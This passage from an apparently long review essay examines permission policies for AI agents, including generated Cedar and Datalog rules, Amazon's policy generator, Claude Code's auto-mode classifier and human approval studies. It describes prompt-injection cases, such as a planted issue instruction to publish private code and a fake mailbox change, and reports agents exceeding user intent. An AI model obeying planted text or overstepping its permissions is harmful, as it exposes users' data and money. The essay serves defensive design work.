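Optimists have a second answer for the standing rules, which is to regenerate them whenever the organisation's own documents change. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, describe a system that does this. Autoformalization means translating ordinary language into formal statements that software can check. The system works in five steps:

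1. Ordinary code reads the tool definitions and produces a list of the actions and fields that rules may mention.
2. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, receives this list, the agent's instructions, the tool definitions and the policy documents. It drafts rules in Cedar, the policy language that AutoCedar also uses.
3. Cedar's checking software looks for syntax errors, unknown fields, contradictory rules and rules that have no effect. The model gets up to three attempts to fix what the software finds.
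4. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares the rules with the meaning of the documents, and a second pass checks its verdict. Problems go back to the first model.
5. Once the rules pass, software outside the agent applies them to each tool call. If that software fails, it blocks the call.

The third step helps with maintenance. If a developer renames an argument, a rule that still uses the old name fails the check, so someone finds out before the rule silently stops working.

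Mondl and colleagues tested the system on MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work with medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so they used one that other researchers had written for it. Those researchers had coded 23 of the policy's 88 rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues generated Cedar rules from the full policy, then used recordings of earlier agent runs to check which runs the rules would have blocked.

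| Recorded runs on ordinary tasks | All runs blocked | Blocked runs among those that tried to change a record |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sends web requests directly | 91 of 300 | 89 of 89 |
| Agent uses purpose-built tools | 173 of 300 | 79 of 84 |
| The same tools with the hand-coded rules | 167 of 300 | 85 of 86 |

Mondl and colleagues present this as evidence that the generated rules cover more of the policy than the 23 hand-coded ones, which is probably true. But the generated rules also blocked 253 of the 259 runs (98%) that tried to change a record, and these were ordinary tasks without an attacker. One of the two rules that fired most often requires confirmation before any change. An agent blocked by this rule during a live run might ask for confirmation and continue, but a recording can't show that. Mondl and colleagues write that runs without an attempted change can't be blocked, but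 their counts imply that the rules blocked 94 of the 216 such runs that used purpose-built tools.

They measured coverage, not whether agents could finish their work. They warn, based on their field testing, that developers turn protection off entirely when policies are too narrow, but they give no figures.

### Are the documents good enough?

Regenerating a policy can keep its rules at most as current as the documents it draws on. If a company rebuilds its policy every night from a handbook last revised in 2023, the policy will still contain the 2023 rules, even though it carries today's date.

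The medical test avoids this problem because GPT-5.2 drafted the 88-rule policy for research, so it had no forgotten sections and no department had ignored it for years. The policy was still incomplete. To make the comparison fair, Mondl and colleagues had a language model copy further constraints from the code of the other researchers' tools, since nobody could have derived them from the policy text. These constraints supplied 14 of the 29 blocking rules that fired.

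Real documents are likely to leave out more. In the Reparo tests, policies written from documentation alone matched far fewer of the expected decisions than policies written from the documentation, code and comments together. Handbooks also rely on readers' judgement. People can follow "Managers may approve reasonable travel costs", but a machine-checked rule needs an amount, and the generator will have to invent one if nobody supplies it.

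### A specification that people write and keep

In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) leave the policy to people. Users of their system, FORGE (formerly PCAS), supply rules in Datalog, a logic language. The system records which messages, files and tool results could have influenced each action. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if both untrusted text and sensitive data could have influenced it.

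That rule doesn't mention a task, a person or a particular version of a tool, so it may stay correct for years. The facts it relies on change much faster, and someone has to keep track of which files are sensitive and which recipients are outsiders.

According to *Before the Tool Call* (2026), PCAS raised policy compliance from 48% to 93%. In the newer version's AgentDojo test, its rules cut attack success from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. In simulated airline customer service, rules based on the airline's written policy raised task success from 74.7% to 81.5%. Blocking a forbidden booking or cancellation gave the agent a chance to correct its mistake.

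Palumbo and colleagues say that the system can't make up for a condition the policy omits, and call correctness "a separate authoring obligation". A language model can translate written instructions into Datalog, but they don't guarantee that the translation is correct. They recommend checking that every requirement has a corresponding rule, and vice versa.

If the airline introduces a new cancellation policy and its Datalog rules are maintained by hand, one person edits the handbook and another edits the rules, and the two can stop matching. With Mondl and colleagues' system, someone edits the handbook and reruns the generator. But the model may also reword rules that nobody meant to change, so someone still has to compare the new rules with the old ones. Neither group tested its system on a policy that changed over time.

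### Versions, templates and rules that add up

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents: Policies on Paths* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) comes closer to describing the upkeep. It sets out a design in which rules take account of everything an agent has done so far in a task. The paper is conceptual and has no experiments, and its example is a product from Kyvvu, a company where Kaptein and Khan work.

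In this design, compliance officers choose templates, such as "require approval before this type of action", and fill in the details. Each agent has a registered fingerprint of its definition. If someone revises an agent's prompt or adds a tool, the fingerprint no longer matches, and the agent can't start a task until someone registers it again. A company could treat a policy generator the same way and retest it whenever its prompt or model version changes.

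Policies have version numbers too, and the log records which version was in force at each step. Kaptein and colleagues recommend that a new rule should at first only flag actions, so that the company can see what it would have blocked. This matters because sensible rules can block work together that none of them would block alone. In their design, each rule *j* gives an action a score π<sub>*j*</sub> between 0 and 1, the probability that the action breaks the rule. The combined score is

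*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − π<sub>*n*</sub>)

Suppose the system stops any action with a combined score above 0.5, and every rule gives a certain email a score of 0.1. With six rules, the combined score is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 0.47, and the email goes out. A seventh rule raises it to 0.52, and the email is stopped. The person who added the seventh rule may have tested it alone and found nothing wrong. The formula treats the rules as independent, so the combined score overstates the risk when several rules respond to the same harmless feature. Kaptein and colleagues expect most rules in practice to give only 0 or 1, which makes such build-up less common, but they say that tools for managing these interactions in large policy sets don't exist yet.

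### Less work, but wider mistakes

Per-task generation therefore moves maintenance from many policies to a few shared inputs. To illustrate the gains and risks with invented figures, suppose a company has 100 agents. Either each agent has its own standing policy, or all of them use a generator with 10 shared inputs. Each policy or input changes 12 times a year, and one change in 50 contains a mistake.

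| | 100 standing policies | 10 shared inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a year | 1,200 | 120 |
| Staff time | 600 hours, at half an hour each | 240 hours, at two hours each |
| Mistakes a year | 24 | 2.4 |
| Agents affected by each mistake | 1 | Up to 100 |
| Total effect, in agents affected | 24 | Up to 240 |

The work falls by 60%, even though each shared change takes four times as long, but the mistakes could affect ten times as many agents in total. That is an upper limit, since an error in the calendar tool's description affects only tasks that use the calendar. The company could use the 360 hours it saves for testing, adding three hours to each shared change. If that reduced mistakes to one in 500, they would affect the same total number of agents as before.

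A mistake in a shared input is also easier to catch when it blocks too much than when it allows too much. If the input wrongly blocks the email tool, dozens of people will complain the same morning, and one correction will fix every agent. But nobody will complain if it wrongly leaves the recipient field unrestricted, and the excess permission will reach many more tasks than it would have with separate policies.

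On balance, the optimists are right that writing a policy for each task takes less work, at least for companies with many agents and varied tasks. Their stronger claim, that a policy for one task can't go stale, is true only of the policy's text, because an outdated list of permissions will put the same mistakes into every new policy generated from it.

To compare generated policies with standing ones properly, researchers would need to follow comparable groups of working agents under each for a year or more. They would have to record each change to a tool, role or document, how long the company took to update the generator's inputs, and what the generated policies wrongly allowed or blocked in the meantime. They would also have to record the staff hours spent on maintenance in both groups.

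Nobody appears to have published such data. Kaptein and colleagues say that they lack enough operational data even to check whether their risk scores match real violations. Only 72 of the 435 works surveyed in *Always-On Agents* deal with an agent's authority. The MCP studies tracked how tools changed but included no policies, and the main tests of generated policies kept the tools fixed. A company that already uses a generator could start with less effort by keeping a set of tasks with known correct permissions and rerunning the generator on them each month with its current inputs.

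## Who approves a generated policy, and what deployed agents use

A company can keep a set of tasks with known correct permissions only if somebody can say which permissions are correct. For an ordinary program, that is usually the developer. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent may have no such person. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, and others can check the list against the code. An agent has no fixed program to check, and often nobody has a more detailed intention for the task than the sentence the user typed.

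In their example, a user asks a browser agent to comment "that we're done" on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. A narrow policy would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else in GitLab or the browser. The user knows whether 745 is the right issue, but she probably couldn't write or check the policy. The company that built the agent could do both, but it knows nothing about issue 745.

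### Four possible owners

The user, the user's employer, the agent's developer, or the platform could own the policy. The platform is the company whose service runs the agent or carries its tool calls. One company can be both developer and platform, as Anthropic is for its coding agent, Claude Code.

| Possible owner | Knowledge | Authority | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Knows what the task is for, but often not what a command does | Can grant what her own account can do | Wants the task finished |
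| Agent developer | Knows the tools, but not the tasks or the customer's rules | Chooses the tools and the default settings | Hears about blocked work sooner than about excess permissions |
| Employer | Knows which data are sensitive and who may approve what, but not each task | Controls the accounts and can bind every employee | Pays for a breach, though its security team doesn't do the work that a narrow policy blocks |
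| Platform | Sees how agents fail across many customers, but not one customer's rules | Can set defaults and refuse calls | Earns more when agents run longer, and loses customers after a disaster |

None of the four is strong in every column. Netflix's central team could take ownership of old permissions because it had records of their use, but no such records exist for a new task. A company can instead divide the decisions between approvers. Only the user can say whether today's task includes paying Acme, while her employer should decide whether any agent may pay a new supplier without a second approval.

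### What a request leaves out

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that people have to stay involved because intent comes from them. A request such as "fix this bug" leaves open whether the agent may change the database. If the user never expressed a view on that, even a more capable model can't infer one from her request. They cite an experiment on underspecified programming tasks in which agents that could ask for clarification succeeded up to 74% more often than agents that couldn't.

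They also argue that a direct instruction is more reliable than an inference. If a user permits reading only in a project folder, ordinary code can check every request the same way. If a language model instead has to decide whether reading the system's password file would help repair a web app, it must guess at things the user never mentioned, and an attacker may be able to influence the guess.

The argument about missing information is sound, and it applies to Progent and Conseca as much as to any later generator. But much of what a request omits is available elsewhere. The company directory has Dana's address, and the user's earlier decisions show what she tends to allow. In one experiment that Wang, Li and Tian cite, a model used context to predict whether users would approve access to their data, and was right 85.1% of the time. An error rate of about one in seven is too high for payments,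 but may be good enough for a first draft. Wang, Li and Tian recommend that models draft policies for people to edit, so they disagree with the optimists mainly about who should make the final decision.

### 21 products in April 2026

To support the argument, Wang, Li and Tian compared 59 research papers with 21 widely used agent products as of April 2026. This table shows how many of each included five kinds of protection:

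| Protection | Products | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Scope settings, such as permitted folders | 16 | 4 |
| Human approval while the agent works | 15 | 5 |
| Policies that people write | 14 | 13 |
| Labels that mark data as trusted or untrusted | 0 | 8 |
| Automatic checks against the user's intent | 0 | 5 |

The count of 14 for policies may be too high, because the 14 policy layers in the detailed list belong to only 11 products. Three are part of Claude Code and two are part of the coding tool Cursor. Eleven of the 14 layers contain rules that somebody sets before deployment, and the other three last for a session. Wang, Li and Tian found no product that generated or rewrote its policy during a task.

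Users write only four of the 14 layers, and two of those four are instructions in ordinary language that the agent's own model is supposed to follow. Wang, Li and Tian call this "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". The layers that independent software enforces mostly require someone who can write configuration files or code. Users therefore tend to get the weakest protection, although they know the most about the task.

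Wang, Li and Tian conclude from the zero in the last row of the table that product teams have learned from experience to trust human participation over automatic checks. The zero is weak evidence for this. By their dating, all five papers on intent checks are from 2025 or 2026, so the companies may not have had time to build the idea into products. The evidence also comes from public documentation, which may omit internal safeguards. In an appendix, Wang, Li and Tian offer two other explanations, both untested. Customers may not value a safeguard they never see, and they may resent an agent that refuses a request for no obvious reason.

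The makers' announcements weaken the inference further. Amazon was already selling a policy generator before the survey's cut-off, and Anthropic had released an automatic check against the user's intent.

### Amazon's policy generator

On 3 March 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, made a policy generator generally available in Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), security, compliance and operations teams can describe a rule in ordinary language, and the service converts it to the policy language Cedar. A gateway outside the agent then checks each tool call against the rules.

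The generator drafts policies from the description and the gateway's information about the available tools. According to AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration*, a draft takes effect only if somebody reviews it and creates a policy from it, and AWS deletes drafts after seven days.

AWS says both technical and non-technical people can use the feature, but they may not be equally able to review its output. Suppose a finance manager writes that support agents may refund customers up to $500, meaning $500 in total for each customer. The generator produces a rule that caps each refund at $500, so an agent could refund the same customer ten times. The manager would recognize the mistake if she could read Cedar, but an engineer who can read it would find that the rule matches her sentence. Bauer and colleagues found the same division among administrators, between people who know the policy and people who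 operate the system.

AWS has since extended the generator to convert whole policy documents into Dogwood, an open-source language that can also restrict the sequence of an agent's actions (*Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*). A company could presumably use such rules to stop repeated refunds, but someone would first have to recognise the need for one.

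AWS offers generated policies in a commercial product, but it doesn't appear to have published how many customers use the generator or how often reviewers correct its drafts. The generator writes standing rules for an organisation rather than a new policy for each user's request, so those rules still need maintenance.

### Automatic approval in coding agents

The makers of coding agents have mostly automated the approval of individual actions rather than the writing of policies. Claude Code used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. On 24 March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a research preview of auto mode, in which a language model makes those decisions. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans on 14 August, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In October, Anthropic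 announced that most of its Claude apps would follow.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files and editing them inside the project folder need no approval. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block them. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, erring towards blocking. If the answer is to block, it assesses the action again, reasoning step by step.

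The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or the agent's explanations. Hostile text on a web page therefore can't reach it directly, and the agent's explanations can't influence its decisions. This addresses much of the concern that an attacker could mislead both the agent and the model that checks it. However, without the results, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it.

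Users and administrators can change the classifier's rules. By default, it has more than twenty blocking rules and treats only the user's current code repository as trusted. Someone who knows the company's other systems has to list them, or the classifier may treat a routine upload as a leak.

A wrongly blocked action causes little disruption. The agent receives the reason, typically makes one more attempt, and usually finds another way, whereas an administrator might spend hours tracing a missing permission. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%, or about 40.

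The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. For example, it treated one user's request to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the change's history. Wang, Li and Tian's point about missing information applies here, because the user's words alone don't show what the user would accept.

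OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex on 23 April (OpenAI, 2026). Codex runs in a sandbox, which limits its access to files and the network. When Codex asks to go beyond those limits, a second agent reviews the request in place of the user, but the limits themselves stay the same. OpenAI measured how often the reviewer approved requests in its own employees' work, but tested safety partly on invented cases because real work contains too few dangerous ones.

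Neither feature writes a narrower policy. Auto mode blocks some dangerous calls, but the agent keeps the user's access to files, accounts and servers. If the classifier allows the wrong command, the agent may have the permissions to run it. Codex's sandbox still provides a limit that doesn't depend on a model's judgement, but someone has to set it in advance.

### What users did when they owned the permissions

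Anthropic's figures are the first large record of how users manage an agent's permissions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. These percentages could refer to all users, in which case nearly half had in effect allowed everything, or only to users with such rules, in which case about a quarter of all users had. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

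These rules express users' wishes directly, as Wang, Li and Tian recommend, and ordinary code can enforce them, but they are very broad. In auto mode, Anthropic ignores the broadest ones but leaves them in the user's settings. It is overruling the user on a matter where it probably has better incentives and knowledge than the user does.

Users who still received prompts approved 97% of them. That rate alone doesn't show that they reviewed poorly, because most commands are safe. If one command in 200 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5%. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. In each session, the text of one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also had the classifier judge the same commands.

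| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier 89%. Testers did worse as they saw more prompts, rejecting about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more. If each command had needed approval from both the tester and the classifier, only six more commands would have failed than with the classifier alone.

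This result weakens the case that human approval provides a dependable minimum of safety. But the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, and the study comes from the company that sells the classifier. A careful engineer working on her own company's servers would probably do better. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

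It also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged between May and June. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A language model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

People were much more willing to object to a plan than to a command, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Many probably did so because they wanted different code, not because the plan seemed unsafe. Still, a plan describes the work in terms the user understands, which a shell command often doesn't.

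Some employers have made the decision for their staff. According to Anthropic, Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees and no longer relies on hand-written lists of permitted commands. A policy generator could have made those lists easier to write, but Garner Health instead adopted a system that judges each action. This suggests that policy generators have to compete with systems that leave fewer policies to maintain.

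### When hostile text reaches the policy's author

A model that only judges tool calls can ignore most untrusted text, but a policy generator sometimes needs to read it. A generator that reads an email has to distinguish facts about the task from an attacker's attempts to change the task. Both are written as ordinary sentences, so the generator can't reliably tell them apart by their wording.

Approval doesn't remove this problem, as the emailed change of address in the Progent example showed. If a message tells the invoice agent that the accounts department has a new mailbox, a user who works with Dana every day may know the message is false, but a user who doesn't will probably approve the new address because the request fits her task and she wants to finish.

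*Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) studies this problem in systems that companies use to share trade documents under machine-checked agreements. It proposes that an agent may draft a rule, but only a person may put it into force. This prevents an agent from granting itself permissions, but Lee and Lee acknowledge that an agent could still draft a harmful rule that an honest person then approves.

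The researchers tested 90 single changes to one agreement, each on 344,512 requests. Without any filter, 75 of the changes altered what the agreement allowed or required. Six of these altered only the classification of a data field, not the policy's text, and a checker that compared the old and new policies passed all six. FORGE's rules also depend on somebody labelling files as sensitive, so a company that used it would need to control label changes as carefully as rule changes.

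Lee and Lee estimate from their measurements that a central team reviewing such changes would need one approver for every 20 to 138 participating organisations. The experiment with Anthropic's testers supports their assumption that approvers are honest but have limited attention.

### Requests that an owner can judge

In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, published in October 2026, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa try to make approval requests rarer and easier to judge. The agent starts with a small set of permissions. Its owner decides in advance how much more it may borrow, and the organisation's security team forbids certain combinations altogether. Borrowed permissions expire, and the agent pays for them from a budget that refills over time:

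cost per minute = *s* × (the sum of *h* × *w* for every borrowed permission)

The weight *w* reflects what a permission allows, such as 1 for reading and 3 for writing. The factor *h* starts at 1 and grows when the agent keeps making requests. The multiplier *s* grows as the session approaches a forbidden combination. In the main example, no session may combine untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change things. *s* is 1.5 when the session has one of these and 3 when it has two. The software refuses any request that would add the third.

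Suppose an agent is summarising issues in a public code repository, and one issue contains a planted instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent asks to read one private repository after another. Holding access to the first uses about 3.5 units a minute, holding access to eight uses 49.3, and the agent doesn't have enough units for a ninth. The software asks the owner only at that point, and it adds the agent's further requests to the same question. The owner sees one request to read 22 private repositories during a task that was supposed to summarise public issues. She can find that strange without knowing anything about the code. With separate prompts, she would have made 22 decisions, each about a single repository.

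These figures come from a simulation with illustrative numbers. By the time the owner sees the request, the agent already has access to eight private repositories, and it can copy a file in seconds. The ban on combining access to private repositories with tools that can send data out stops the agent from publishing the code, but only if somebody has labelled those repositories and tools correctly.

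Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa also want the software to explain each request using trusted facts, such as the user's task, the permissions requested and the kinds of data the session has touched. The agent's own explanation isn't reliable, because a planted instruction may have shaped it. In the invoice example, the agent might explain that the accounts department has a new mailbox. The software would instead report that the user asked to forward an invoice, and that the agent is requesting permission to write to an address that isn't in the company directory. A user could act on that report without having heard of prompt injection.

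Nobody has tested whether owners make better decisions when requests are grouped and explained. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose user studies that compare such requests with separate prompts, measuring how often owners approve malicious requests and how long they take to decide. They also want to know how owners respond over months to suggestions to make frequently borrowed permissions permanent, since a series of reasonable additions can recreate the broad access the system was meant to avoid. Anthropic's experiment covered only separate prompts for individual commands. Researchers could repeat it with the request for 22 repositories and see whether more than 13.6% of testers say no.
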